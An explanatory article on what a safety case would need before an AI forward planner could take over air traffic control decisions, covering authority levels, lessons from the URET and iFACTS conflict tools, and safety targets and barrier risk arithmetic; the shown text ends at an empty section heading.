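# The safety case for moving air traffic control decisions from controllers to an AI forward planner

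## How controllers keep aircraft apart and what a forward planner would change

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. One controller or a small team handles each block of airspace, called a sector. Controllers direct flights by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions, usually spoken over the radio, to fly a particular route, level, heading or speed. An airliner flying under instrument rules may not change its path without the controller's approval, except in an emergency.

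The separation minimum is the least distance allowed between two aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the course that the British air traffic provider NATS gives its trainees, in which aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted breach of that minimum. A loss of separation is an actual breach, which is serious but seldom a near-collision. For example, two jets that pass 4 nautical miles (more than 7 kilometres) apart at the same level have lost separation. Collisions are far rarer. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so that rate means one collision every eight or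 nine years.

A forward planner is software that predicts traffic and proposes or makes changes to routes, levels or times before a problem develops. Controllers mostly resolve a conflict in the last several minutes before it would occur, whereas a planner might remove it an hour or more earlier. Whether it could do so safely depends on which existing safeguards it would replace and which would remain as backup.

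### The layers of conflict management

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out three layers of defence in its *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (2005).

Strategic conflict management is the first layer, and it covers designing routes and airspace, balancing demand against capacity, and sequencing traffic. Katz and colleagues give a simple example in which eastbound flights cruise at odd altitudes and westbound flights at even ones, so head-on traffic is already separated before a controller acts. ICAO uses "strategic" to mean only "in advance of tactical", so a reroute in mid-flight can count. This layer is meant to reduce the number of conflicts that reach controllers to a suitable level, but is not expected to remove them all.

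Separation provision is the tactical work of keeping each aircraft at least the minimum distance from other traffic and from hazards such as terrain. ICAO describes it as a loop of detecting a conflict from current positions and predicted paths, choosing a solution, passing it to the aircraft, and monitoring the result. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), a NASA study of automated separation, gives separation provision a time horizon of seconds to tens of minutes, compared with tens of minutes to days for strategic measures.

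Collision avoidance systems act once separation has broken down. ICAO does not let a provider count them when it calculates whether separation provision is safe enough, so advocates of a planner cannot argue that it is safe enough because the cockpit alarm would catch its mistakes.

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, describes the layers in its *ACAS Guide* (2025) as a series of barriers, each meant to stop what the previous one missed. The guide adds that if every barrier fails, the aircraft may still avoid a collision by chance.

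### One flight through the layers

Suppose an airliner is due to leave in three hours for a busy airport. Flow management affects it first. Traffic managers compare the number of flights due to use each airport and sector with the number it can handle, and they delay departures or change routes where demand is too high. They plan hours ahead, sometimes a day or more. They manage the volume of traffic and aren't responsible for keeping this airliner away from any particular aircraft.

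Once the airliner is flying, controllers in each sector on its route take charge of it in turn. Busy en route sectors commonly have two controllers. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what level the airliner will enter and leave, and checks that agreement against other traffic due at the same time. This controller looks roughly a quarter of an hour ahead. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) gave their research planner a 15-minute look-ahead for arriving traffic to match typical sector practice. The tactical controller speaks to the pilots and manages traffic from the present to perhaps ten minutes ahead. The split varies from country to country, and in quiet hours one person may do both jobs.

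If the tactical controller misses a conflict, the short term conflict alert may catch it. This ground system compares radar tracks and puts a warning on the controller's screen. EUROCONTROL's guidelines (2017) give a warning time of up to two minutes. The alert offers no solution, so within that time the controller has to take in the situation, devise an instruction and transmit it, the pilot has to read it back and act on it, and the aircraft has to respond. EUROCONTROL also tells providers to ignore the alert when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take.

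The cockpit collision avoidance system comes last. It works independently of the ground by interrogating the transponders of nearby aircraft. At cruising levels the usual version, TCAS II, warns the crew of traffic at most 48 seconds before the closest approach and orders a vertical manoeuvre at most 35 seconds before. At 2,000 feet above the ground those times fall to 25 and 15 seconds. The crew follow the order even if it contradicts the controller's clearance. EUROCONTROL wants the ground alert to sound at least 30 seconds before the first cockpit order, but it sometimes sounds much later than that, and occasionally after the order.

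### Why the controller's view is short

A controller's screen shows each aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and the controller also has the flight plans and the clearances in force. The controller has to predict everything else, and predictions quickly become less accurate the further ahead they extend. A jet at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute. If the estimate of its ground speed is 5 per cent out, for example because the wind differs from the forecast, its predicted position is wrong by 6 nautical miles after 15 minutes, which is more than the sideways minimum. After an hour the error is 24 nautical miles. Climbs are harder to predict because the rate depends on the aircraft's weight and on choices by the crew that the controller does not know. A controller who acted on every possible conflict an hour ahead would move many aircraft that were never going to come into conflict.

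Human capacity also limits what a controller can keep in view. Lacher and colleagues list surveillance technology, radio congestion and mental workload as the constraints on how much traffic a sector can hold. EUROCONTROL justifies the ground alert partly by arguing that people tend to attend selectively and look for information that supports a decision they have already made, so they can miss a conflict in plain view.

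Sector boundaries also make it harder to resolve conflicts early. A speed change of 10 knots, made half an hour before a conflict, shifts an aircraft by 5 nautical miles, which might resolve the conflict with hardly any disturbance to the flight. But at that point the aircraft is probably in another sector, on another frequency, and the controller there has no reason to slow it down.

### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

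Since prediction is unreliable, controllers learn to lean on it as little as they can. Two aircraft on crossing climbs show how.

Suppose flight A is climbing through 20,000 feet to 34,000, and flight B is climbing through 26,000 feet to 36,000. Each is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute. Their tracks cross 40 nautical miles ahead, and both will reach the crossing in five minutes.

The controller could clear both flights to their final levels. At the expected climb rates, A will cross at 27,500 feet and B at 33,500, which puts them 6,000 feet apart, well above the minimum. The controller is then *maintaining* separation, meaning that the aircraft meet the minimum now and will continue to meet it if the climbs go as expected or somebody steps in when they do not. If B's climb slows to 300 feet a minute, B will also reach the crossing at 27,500 feet unless a further instruction is given and obeyed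 in time.

Or the controller could stop A at 25,000 feet until the tracks have crossed. B has already passed 26,000 feet and is still climbing. However slowly it climbs, the two stay at least 1,000 feet apart, even if the radio fails or another problem takes the controller's attention. This is *ensured* separation, in which clearances are arranged so that aircraft stay apart even if no further instruction is given. It interrupts A's climb and requires one more radio call, but NATS accepts these drawbacks. According to Carvell and colleagues, this fail-safe method underlies all the controlling technique in NATS's basic course.

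The distinction determines what happens when a planner's software stops. If its clearances have left traffic in ensured separation, the aircraft will stay safely apart for some minutes after a controller takes over. A planner that relies on a stream of small corrections would instead leave converging aircraft to a controller who did not make the plan.

### What a forward planner does differently

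Computers have long helped controllers make predictions, but people still make the decisions. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) found that automation had largely taken over simpler tasks, such as computing and displaying aircraft positions, while controllers still mostly resolved conflicts themselves. Nearly three decades later, Carvell and colleagues describe much the same division. Tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but no operational system makes the controller's decisions. The closest, in their view, is ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that runs on hand-written rules.

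A forward planner also does the choosing. One example is Agent Mallard, a research planner from Kent and colleagues. It runs on a digital twin, a simulation of real airspace built from operational data, from the British research programme Project Bluebird. Mallard first draws up the most efficient plan for every aircraft in the sector or due to enter it within 15 minutes, ignoring conflicts. It then simulates up to an hour of traffic under several conditions: the expected wind, other plausible winds, slow pilot responses, and a 15-minute loss of radio contact in which every aircraft continues on its last clearance.

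When the simulation shows two aircraft coming too close, Mallard picks a remedy from a ranked list of standard controller techniques and writes it into both flight plans. It then simulates the whole sector again, because moving one flight clear of another may put it in the way of a third. If a new conflict appears, Mallard keeps searching, undoing earlier choices and trying other combinations if necessary. It issues clearances only from a complete set of plans that has passed the simulation, and it ties them to conditions ("turn once the gap exceeds 5 miles") instead of clock times, so timing errors do less harm. Mallard repeats this cycle every few seconds.

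The lost-radio simulation applies ensured separation in software. It tests only the situations that the digital twin generates, so if the twin never generates a slow climb, nobody has tested one. Mallard's task is easier than a working controller's in one respect, because it assumes that aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided lanes, which removes most of the uncertainty about their sideways position. Kent and colleagues have so far run Mallard on simplified scenarios.

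The bigger change is that the planner would resolve some conflicts in ICAO's strategic layer, for example forty minutes ahead, before they reach the tactical controller. This should lower the controller's workload, but the conflicts that still reached the controller would tend to be ones the planner had failed to predict or had created.

As of late 2026, planners advise people. SMART, the planning software that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in September, makes recommendations to traffic managers, who accept or reject them. Controllers still separate aircraft, as the head of the company that built SMART stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix* (2026).

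### The safety case

To let a planner take decisions that controllers now make, its sponsors would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence is the tests, analyses and operating records that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. It is the part people most often leave out, because they assume that a large number of test results is enough.

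An invented example for the crossing climbs might run as follows.

- Claim: above 20,000 feet in this sector, with radar working, the planner's clearances keep crossing flights at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart for 15 minutes without further instruction.
- Argument: an independent checker, a separate and simpler program, compares each clearance with those already in force and blocks any that overlap, so an unsafe clearance reaches a pilot only if planner and checker fail on the same case.
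- Evidence: a trial on one million recorded and simulated crossings, with a count of the unsafe clearances that the planner produced and of those that got past the checker.

A critic could challenge each line. The claim does not cover a radar failure, so another claim must. The argument fails if the planner and checker both rely on the same faulty flight data. The million crossings may include very few of the sagging climbs that cause the trouble.

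Real safety cases contain layers of such claims. In EUROCONTROL's outline case for the short term conflict alert, numbered arguments support a safety objective. One is that the functional and performance requirements are correct and fit the way the alert is meant to operate. Another is that the human-factors requirements are enough for the alert to work as specified. The alert only gives warnings, so a planner that issued clearances would need a much more extensive case. Nobody could start writing it without an exact list of the decisions that would move from controllers to the planner.

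## Defining which decisions move from the controller to the planner

For each decision that would move from the controller to the planner, sponsors have to state who makes it, how long they have to make it, and what happens if nobody acts. A phrase such as "the planner assists the controller" is too vague for a safety case, because it could describe either a screen of traffic forecasts or a program that sends clearances to aircraft.

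### Five levels of authority

A planner can have one of five levels of authority over a decision. The times in the table are illustrative, because the actual times depend on how far ahead the planner predicts and how long the remedy takes to work.

| Level | What the planner does | Who decides | Time to decide | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows predicted congestion | Traffic manager | Tens of minutes to two hours | Flights arrive as planned, possibly more than the sector can handle |
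| 2 | Flags conflicts | Controller, who also works out the remedy | Up to about 20 minutes | The conflict remains until the tactical controller spots it |
| 3 | Proposes a solution that a person must accept | Controller | A few minutes, until the proposal expires | No clearance goes out and the conflict remains |
| 4 | Acts unless a person objects | Planner, subject to a veto | A fixed window of perhaps one or two minutes | The clearance goes out |
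| 5 | Issues clearances directly | Planner | None beforehand | The clearance stands unless a person corrects it afterwards |

Suppose that at 14:00 the planner predicts that two cruising jets will come too close at 14:25, and that slowing one by 20 knots would prevent it. At level 1 a traffic manager sees only that the sector will be busy. At level 2 the controller sees both call signs in red and works out what to do. At level 3 the controller sees the speed change with a button to accept it. At level 4 the same message appears with a countdown, and at level 5 the controller learns that the planner has already told the jet to slow down.

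The biggest step is from level 3 to level 4. If a busy controller ignores a proposal at level 3, the controller loses the benefit of the planner, but the traffic stays as it was and the conflict will come up again in the ordinary way. At level 4, an ignored proposal goes to the aircraft as a clearance. The planner cannot tell whether the controller agreed or was on the telephone to the next sector, so when a controller is overloaded, aircraft can receive clearances that no human has checked.

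One planner can work at different levels for different decisions, for example level 4 for small speed changes and level 3 for new routes. The level in use can also drift from the specified level. If a controller accepts every proposal without reading it, a level 3 planner is in effect working at level 5.

### How these compare with the European levels

The *Automation roadmap* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic management research partnership, sorts automation by the role it leaves to the human. An "enhanced decision-maker" makes every decision using an overview of the feasible options, which is closest to levels 1 and 2 here. A "director" judges the automation's best solution, improves it where necessary and has the final say, as at level 3. A "supervisor" chooses which aircraft or tasks the automation handles and can override it. A "safeguarder" watches over a system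 that runs by itself, as at level 5.

The supervisor's role doesn't match any single level, because its definition leaves open whether the override comes before the aircraft receives the clearance (level 4) or after (level 5). That may not matter much in a research plan, but a safety case has to settle it, because showing that a person can veto a clearance takes different evidence from showing that they can correct one the aircraft has already received. Similarly, the safeguarder's definition has the system "suggest" handing back some control when it detects that it may be about to leave the conditions it was built for, but does not cover what happens if the person doesn't respond.

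The European scheme usefully adds that the supervisor picks the aircraft, so a scope statement should say who switches the planner on and for which flights. The roadmap forecasts that European air traffic management will reach the director's role by 2035 and, only for certain phases of flight, the safeguarder's role by 2045. On that timetable, advice will remain the normal arrangement for years, so it matters whether advice needs a safety case.

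### Whether an advisory tool needs a safety case

Experience with two conflict probes, which are tools that search predicted flight paths for conflicts, suggests that the controller's job changes after such a tool arrives. Sponsors of a planner at levels 1 to 3 might assume that the job stays the same and argue that the planner needs no safety case. On their argument, the controller remains responsible for separation and can ignore the advice, so a bad suggestion cannot reach an aircraft unless a qualified person agrees with it. There is some support for this in the National Research Council's view in 1998 that controllers were unlikely to overtrust tools that only helped them to build their own solutions, since such tools recommended nothing.

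The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) began as a prototype at the FAA's Indianapolis and Memphis centres in 1996–97. By December 2006 it was running at all 20 of the agency's en route centres, according to AINonline's *URET comes online en route centers* (2006). *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites* (Walker, 2004) describes how it worked. URET combined flight plans and radar tracks with aircraft performance and forecast winds to project each flight up to 20 minutes ahead, and it adjusted the projection if the aircraft's speed or climb rate differed from the prediction. On average it gave about 12 minutes' warning of a predicted conflict. A controller could also enter a trial change of route or level and check it for conflicts before anyone spoke to the pilot. Controllers still decided whether to look at an alert, and whether and how to act on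 it.

The British tool, iFACTS, entered service at the Swanwick centre in 2011. NATS's *Automation and ATC* (2015) explains that it predicts flight paths from radar, weather data, a model of aircraft behaviour and the controller's own inputs. It also monitors whether aircraft keep to their clearances. Controllers can look up to 18 minutes ahead and try out a level, heading or speed change before giving the instruction. Both tools are at level 2 because neither proposes a solution, and a forward planner at level 3 would go further.

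Whether a particular tool can do without a safety case depends on three questions:

1. Does the advice change the traffic that a controller must handle?
2. Can the person who receives the advice judge it in the time available?
3. Do staffing or capacity come to depend on it?

URET led more aircraft to take short cuts. Before it arrived, Indianapolis controllers entered about 3,650 flight plan amendments a day. By June 2004 they were entering about 2,800 more a day. Walker put the average saving at 4.5 nautical miles per amendment, or more than 60,000 nautical miles a day across the ten centres then using URET. The rise in amendments is a simple before-and-after comparison, and part of it probably came from URET's point-and-click menus, which made amendments easier to enter. The National Research Council had warned that using such tools extensively to take aircraft off the standard routes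 would make traffic patterns more complex, raising controllers' workload and weakening their grasp of the situation.

Even a level 1 display can change the traffic. If it wrongly shows spare room in a sector, a traffic manager may send extra flights there. The controller who has to separate those flights never saw the forecast and had no chance to reject it. The same concern applies to SMART, because its advice goes to traffic managers.

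Most controllers did not try to judge the advice. Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, reported more than 48 hours of observation in 18 sectors at four centres. URET produced between 8 and 24 alerts an hour, and controllers checked eight over the whole period, or between about one in 50 and one in 140. Controllers said that many alerts were false, especially where aircraft were climbing or descending. Heavy traffic made this worse, because controllers then put more aircraft on temporary headings without entering them in the computer, so URET raised alerts about paths the aircraft would not fly. Walker heard other complaints, for example that the list of flights did not show which other aircraft was involved.

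Ignoring an alert did little harm at level 2, because the controllers went on looking for conflicts themselves. With a level 4 planner, controllers with the same habits would have approved nearly every clearance it proposed. A more accurate planner might get more attention, but its sponsors would have to show that with working controllers at busy times. A controller who uses iFACTS to test a change already has that change in mind, and can judge the answer more easily than an unprompted proposal about aircraft that are still 20 minutes apart.

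Staffing came to depend on URET without anyone planning it. URET's designers meant it for the planning controller in a two-person team. But its electronic flight list replaced the paper strips that controllers had to mark and rearrange by hand, and with less of that work to do, one person could run a sector for longer without a planning controller. Walker called the increase in one-person sectors "an unexpected effect". Corker and colleagues saw controllers keep working alone in heavier traffic than the researchers would have expected, and never saw one of them use URET to check a route.

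In Britain, by contrast, extra capacity was an aim from the start. Before iFACTS entered service, FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts* quoted NATS's chief executive as saying that it would help to increase capacity at the rate customers needed. In 2013 NATS reported that the tool had increased airspace capacity by an average of 15 per cent, and by up to 40 per cent in some sectors, with no more operational staff. At the average increase, a sector that used to accept 40 flights an hour would accept 46. If the tool failed at a busy moment, controllers would have to handle six more flights an hour than the sector accepted before the tool was introduced.

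A failure at Swanwick in December 2014 gives an idea of what would follow. The fault was in a flight data server, not in iFACTS, but controllers used the server's data to make decisions. The independent enquiry's report, *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (CAA, 2015), describes how controllers turned to manual methods and restricted the traffic entering their airspace. Eleven minutes after the failure, all departures from London's airports stopped. Engineers restored the system in just over an hour, but the last restriction stayed in place until 20:30, nearly six hours after the failure. The enquiry found no recorded safety events during the fallback. This is good evidence that a prepared fallback can work if the centre can quickly stop new traffic from entering its airspace.

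The safety record after introduction is less clear. NATS reported a significant improvement in safety in the first year of iFACTS but gave no figures. For URET, Corker and colleagues examined reports of operational errors, the FAA's term for losses of separation caused by controllers, at four centres between 1999 and 2002. They found no systematic increase, but the yearly counts were small and erratic (Memphis had 18, 31, 42 and 22), so they could have missed a modest effect in either direction. It was also not a clean before-and-after comparison because, by Walker's account, every sector at Memphis and Indianapolis had been using the prototype since July 1999.

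At Indianapolis in 2002, for instance, 15 of the 61 reports named URET as a source of the error. The controllers' union had negotiated limited immunity for errors during the introduction, which gave controllers a reason to mention URET. The FAA concluded in 2003 that URET had not been the main cause of any operational error, but this does not rule out that it contributed to some. The most common problem in the reports that blamed URET was visual search. The flight list could re-sort itself while a controller was looking elsewhere, and the controller then had to find the aircraft again. On three occasions an observer also saw a controller enter a new clearance in the computer, which made the job look finished on the screen, without telling the pilot.

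These hazards came from a tool that had no authority. The claim that advice needs no safety case therefore fails for URET on all three questions, and for iFACTS at least on capacity. The claim might hold for a tool that doesn't change the traffic, gives people time to judge its advice, and could be withdrawn without requiring more staff or fewer flights. Its sponsors should still write down the answers to the three questions and check them again after a year or so of use, since one-person sectors appeared at the URET centres only once controllers had become used to the tool.

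### A worked scope statement

When URET began giving controllers earlier information about conflicts, nobody had settled whose job it was to resolve one 20 minutes ahead. Corker and colleagues interviewed 21 people about URET's design and found that the developers had concentrated on how to build the system and had hardly considered whether such early planning was part of a controller's work. The training material warned planning controllers not to let trial planning distract them from helping the tactical controller. Walker found that planning controllers rarely asked the previous sector to move an aircraft early, partly because they did not know how busy that sector was.

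A scope statement defines which decisions move from the controller to the planner. The example below is for a hypothetical en-route sector 240 nautical miles long, which a jet at 480 knots crosses in half an hour.

- Function: The planner finds conflicts between cruising flights 17 to 25 minutes before they would occur. It resolves them by changing one flight's speed by up to 20 knots or, if that is not enough, by proposing a new route or level.
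- Authority: Speed changes are at level 4. The planning controller has two minutes to veto each one, after which the planner sends it to the crew by data link (text messages between ground and cockpit). Route and level changes are at level 3, and proposals expire after three minutes. The control room supervisor switches the planner on, and either controller can switch it off.
- Operating limits: The sector covers 30,000 to 40,000 feet. Radar and data link are working, no storms are forecast, and both controllers are at their desks. The sector accepts no more flights than it did before the planner arrived. The planner runs one named version of its software.
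- Exclusions: Controllers keep all decisions about climbing or descending flights, military flights, emergencies, flights not yet on the sector's frequency, and any conflict less than 17 minutes away.

The 17 minutes are the 15 that the remedy needs plus a two-minute veto window for the controller. A speed change of 20 knots shifts an aircraft by 5 nautical miles in 15 minutes. A longer veto window would require earlier predictions or larger speed changes. The traffic limit keeps capacity from depending on the planner, so sponsors who wanted more flights would need a new scope statement and new evidence. The software version matters because suppliers of AI models may update them outside the system owner's control, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The safety case could then describe software that is no longer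 in use.

Excluding flights on other frequencies keeps the example simple, but it gives up most of the expected benefit of a forward planner. A jet two hours away is 960 nautical miles away, or four sectors of this size. For the planner to change that jet's speed, the statement would have to specify which sector's controller can veto the change.

The top claim can now be specific. "The planner is safe" would not do, since it names no place, conditions or rate. A better version is: "Within this scope, the planner keeps the expected accident rate in the sector at or below the target level of safety", the target being the highest accident rate that the change may be expected to produce. The first sub-claims might be these:

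1. Speed changes that fail to remove the conflict, or that create another, are rarer than a stated rate.
2. At the highest permitted traffic, the planning controller vetoes a stated share of those bad speed changes within two minutes.
3. The tactical controller still notices the remaining conflicts early enough to resolve them.
4. When the sector leaves its operating limits, the planner stops sending clearances and cancels any that are waiting for a veto.
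5. With the planner off, the two controllers can separate the traffic already in the sector.

The argument is that, within the limits, a bad speed change leads to an accident only if the planning controller lets it through and the tactical controller then misses the conflict. The last two sub-claims cover the planner's absence. An accident could still happen with all five sub-claims true, for example if a controller enters a clearance but never speaks it, as Corker and colleagues observed. The planner would then record a speed change that the crew never received and go on predicting the flight from the wrong speed. The case therefore needs a sixth sub-claim, that the planner's record of each clearance matches what the crew received and accepted.

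## Setting the safety target and dividing the risk between barriers

The top claim in the scope statement depends on a target level of safety, and several sub-claims depend on "a stated rate" or "a stated share". To set these numbers, sponsors choose a target for all accidents combined, then divide it among the barriers that keep a conflict from becoming a collision.

### Three kinds of target

An absolute target is a fixed accident rate, usually written as a power of ten, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (one accident in a billion flight hours). ICAO tests new en-route separation minima against 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension (sideways, lengthways and vertical), and counts a collision between two aircraft as two accidents. Europe has a ceiling for air traffic management as a whole, which covers accidents to commercial aircraft that would not have happened without some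 air traffic management event. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) gives the ceiling as 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million flight hours. According to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, European states and service providers use the ceiling when they define their own targets.

The European figure is higher partly because it covers more types of accident, including runway collisions and flights into the ground. It is also approximate. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a EUROCONTROL draft, derives an illustrative figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for 2015 from accident data.

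Engineers can design to an absolute target before the system handles any traffic, and they can divide it among components. But the present system may already be much safer than the target requires. Katz and colleagues put the rate of collisions between jet transports at one per 650 million flight hours, a tenth of the European ceiling. The comparison is rough because the ceiling also has to cover other accidents, but a planner might meet the target even if it made mid-air collisions several times more common than they are now.

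A relative target, "no worse than today", closes that gap. It also reduces the effect of some modelling errors, because if a simulation overstates the collision risk fivefold both with and without the planner, the comparison is still correct. But "today" is hard to define. If traffic grows by 20 per cent and the rate per flight hour stays the same, there will be 20 per cent more accidents a year, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that is worse. An average can also hide a transfer of risk, for example from cruising flights to the climbing flights that the controller still handles alone.

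Drafts of the European Union's rule on changes to air traffic services included the phrase "at least as safe as before the change". STAC (2020), the technical centre of the French civil aviation authority, records the industry's objection that this phrase did not fit with defining a set of safety criteria to show that the overall objective was met. The regulation adopted in 2017 kept both ideas. Providers need criteria that, when met, predict the system will be as safe as before, but they may argue for a reduction in safety if, for instance, it is temporary and a later improvement will offset it.

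The British legal principle "as low as reasonably practicable" requires sponsors to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. EUROCONTROL's milder version says that providers that meet the ceiling should still add more safety "whenever reasonable". The principle prevents sponsors from leaving out a cheap safeguard just because the planner already meets the ceiling. But it doesn't include a numerical limit, so sponsors cannot use it to decide whether a planner is safe enough to switch on. Whether a safeguard is worth its cost also depends on how many sectors sponsors assess together. An independent checker may look too expensive for one sector but cheap for fifty sectors that run the same software.

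A sensible safety case treats the absolute rate as an upper limit, requires the planner to match today's rate, and uses reasonable practicability to choose between designs that meet both requirements.

All these targets are based on a fixed separation minimum. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators instead authorise each automated separation system for a minimum distance that depends on its performance. Aircraft using a better system could then fly closer together. This would use some of the safety gain to increase capacity, so the sponsors would have to recalculate the risk at the new distance.

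### The FAA's severity and likelihood matrix

In the United States, sponsors rate each hazard separately. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) defines five severity classes. For aircraft in flight, a fatal collision is catastrophic. A near miss of less than 100 feet is typically classed as hazardous, and one of 100 to 500 feet as major. If the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart and there is ample time to avoid a collision, the event is minor. A minimal event has no immediate safety consequence.

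Analysts estimate the likelihood by dividing how many times they expect the effect to occur by the number of operations or flight hours exposed to it, then finding the likelihood band that contains the result.

| Likelihood | Rate per operation or flight hour | If the hazard affects a whole domain, such as all en-route traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more | At least once a week |
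| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Between once a week and once in three months |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Between once in three months and once in three years |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million | Between once in three years and once in 30 years |
| Extremely improbable | Less than 1 in 1 billion | Less than once in 30 years |

The matrix rates a hazard's risk as high, medium or low based on its severity and likelihood. The FAA will not introduce a change with a high risk until that risk is reduced. Medium risk is acceptable but needs monitoring, with evidence that the safeguards work. A hazard that could cause a fatal collision never falls below medium, even if it is extremely improbable.

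When analysts assess a planner under the manual, they may count an existing safeguard only if it is already part of the operating system and has been shown to work. A new planner's independent checker therefore does not count toward the initial rating. Analysts also cannot treat a clean record as proof of low likelihood, because the conditions that expose the hazard may never have occurred at the facility.

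The FAA's agency-wide policy has its own risk matrices. They apply when the assessment team comes from several branches of the agency, unless all the branches agree on another method. A planner that sends clearances to the cockpit would probably involve the branches that oversee aircraft and crews as well as the one that runs air traffic control.

Sponsors cannot transfer a rating from one country's scheme to another's. Suppose two jets pass 2 nautical miles apart at the same level, but the controller saw the problem in good time and has the situation under control. In the FAA's scheme this is a minor event, because 2 miles is far more than 500 feet. In EUROCONTROL's 2001 scheme it is a major incident, because the jets are less than half the 5-mile minimum apart.

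### The barrier formula

A risk matrix rates hazards one at a time and does not show how a change in one barrier affects the rest. A simple formula does:

collision risk = conflicts arising × share the planner leaves × share the controller misses × share the later barriers miss

The table applies it to 10 million flight hours. All the numbers are illustrative. One conflict arises every ten flight hours, controllers today miss one in 10,000, and the later barriers (the ground alert, the cockpit system and chance) fail to stop one in 10,000 of those missed.

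| | Conflicts arising | Conflicts the planner leaves | Conflicts the controller misses | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, without a planner | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Planner removes 90%, controllers perform as now | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Planner removes 90%, controllers miss ten times the share | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the planner removes 900,000 conflicts without making anyone safer. Controllers might miss a larger share of the remaining conflicts because they get less practice, or because those conflicts are the hard ones. Removing half the conflicts has no safety benefit if the controllers' miss rate doubles, and removing 99 per cent has none if it rises a hundredfold. A very good planner therefore leaves more room for controllers to get worse, but it also gives them far fewer conflicts to practise on.

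ICAO's rule against counting collision avoidance systems limits how sponsors can use the last factor, but they hardly need it for a "no worse than today" target. If the later barriers work as well after the change as before, the factor is the same in every row, so sponsors need only compare the conflicts that get past the controller (100, 10 and 100).

Those conflicts also happen often enough to count, unlike collisions. A sector with 20 aircraft in it at any moment accumulates about 175,000 flight hours a year. At a rate of one collision per billion flight hours, it would have about one every 5,700 years.

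### Traffic growth

The table assumes constant traffic, but sponsors often want a planner so they can handle more flights. Conflicts grow faster than traffic because any aircraft can conflict with any other. Twenty aircraft make 190 possible pairs, and 24 make 276. As a rule of thumb, conflicts rise with the square of traffic, so 20 per cent more flights produce 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as many conflicts. The rule is least reliable where the extra flights use separate routes or levels, or fly at quiet times.

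To bring 144 conflicts back down to 100, the planner has to remove 44 of them, or about 31 per cent. The controller sees fewer conflicts than before only if the planner removes more than that. A target stated per flight hour is easier to meet. Flight hours have also grown by 20 per cent, so conflicts per flight hour have risen by only 20 per cent, and removing about 17 per cent of conflicts is enough to offset the rise. Sponsors should therefore say which of the two targets they mean by "no worse". The 31 per cent target is safer to plan for because the hourly number of conflicts determines the controller's workload.

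NATS reported that iFACTS raised capacity by 15 per cent on average and by 40 per cent in some sectors. By the square law, if traffic grew to match, the 15 per cent rise would bring 32 per cent more conflicts and the 40 per cent rise would nearly double them. Growth also lowers the share of conflicts that controllers can miss before the planner's safety gain is lost. If the planner removes 90 per cent of conflicts, that limit is ten times their present share with no growth in traffic, and about seven times with 20 per cent growth.

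### Risk removed and risk added

The formula so far counts only conflicts that would have arisen anyway, but a planner also creates some, for example by slowing one jet into the path of another. Suppose that 1 per cent of its 900,000 interventions create a new conflict. That adds 9,000 to the 100,000 it leaves. A controller who believes the planner has dealt with a flight may stop watching it. If controllers miss these new conflicts 50 times as often as ordinary ones, they will miss 45 of them and 10 of the others. The total of 55 is still below today's 100, but the planner's errors now account for four-fifths of it.

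Collision avoidance systems have had this problem. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) examined two faults in version 7.0 of TCAS II, the cockpit system. The report illustrates one with the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. The other was that crews often manoeuvred in the wrong direction when the system told them to adjust their vertical speed. An initial calculation put the combined collision risk from both faults at 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is above the tolerable rate and equal to one collision every three years in European airspace. Version 7.1 contains remedies for both. Counting the collisions that TCAS prevented would not have revealed these faults, however high the count.

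The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ10-02a* (2019), a safety assessment of improved tools for finding and resolving conflicts, counts the risks a tool reduces separately from those it adds. In the "success approach", analysts identify the existing risks that a tool should reduce when it works properly, such as a planning controller's failure to spot a conflict. In the "failure approach", they list the hazards that the tool introduces. It might hide a real conflict, or report a false one and lead the controller to make an unnecessary change. The list also includes a hazard that can occur when the tool is working correctly, in which a controller misreads the display and makes a bad decision.

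### Europe's accident model

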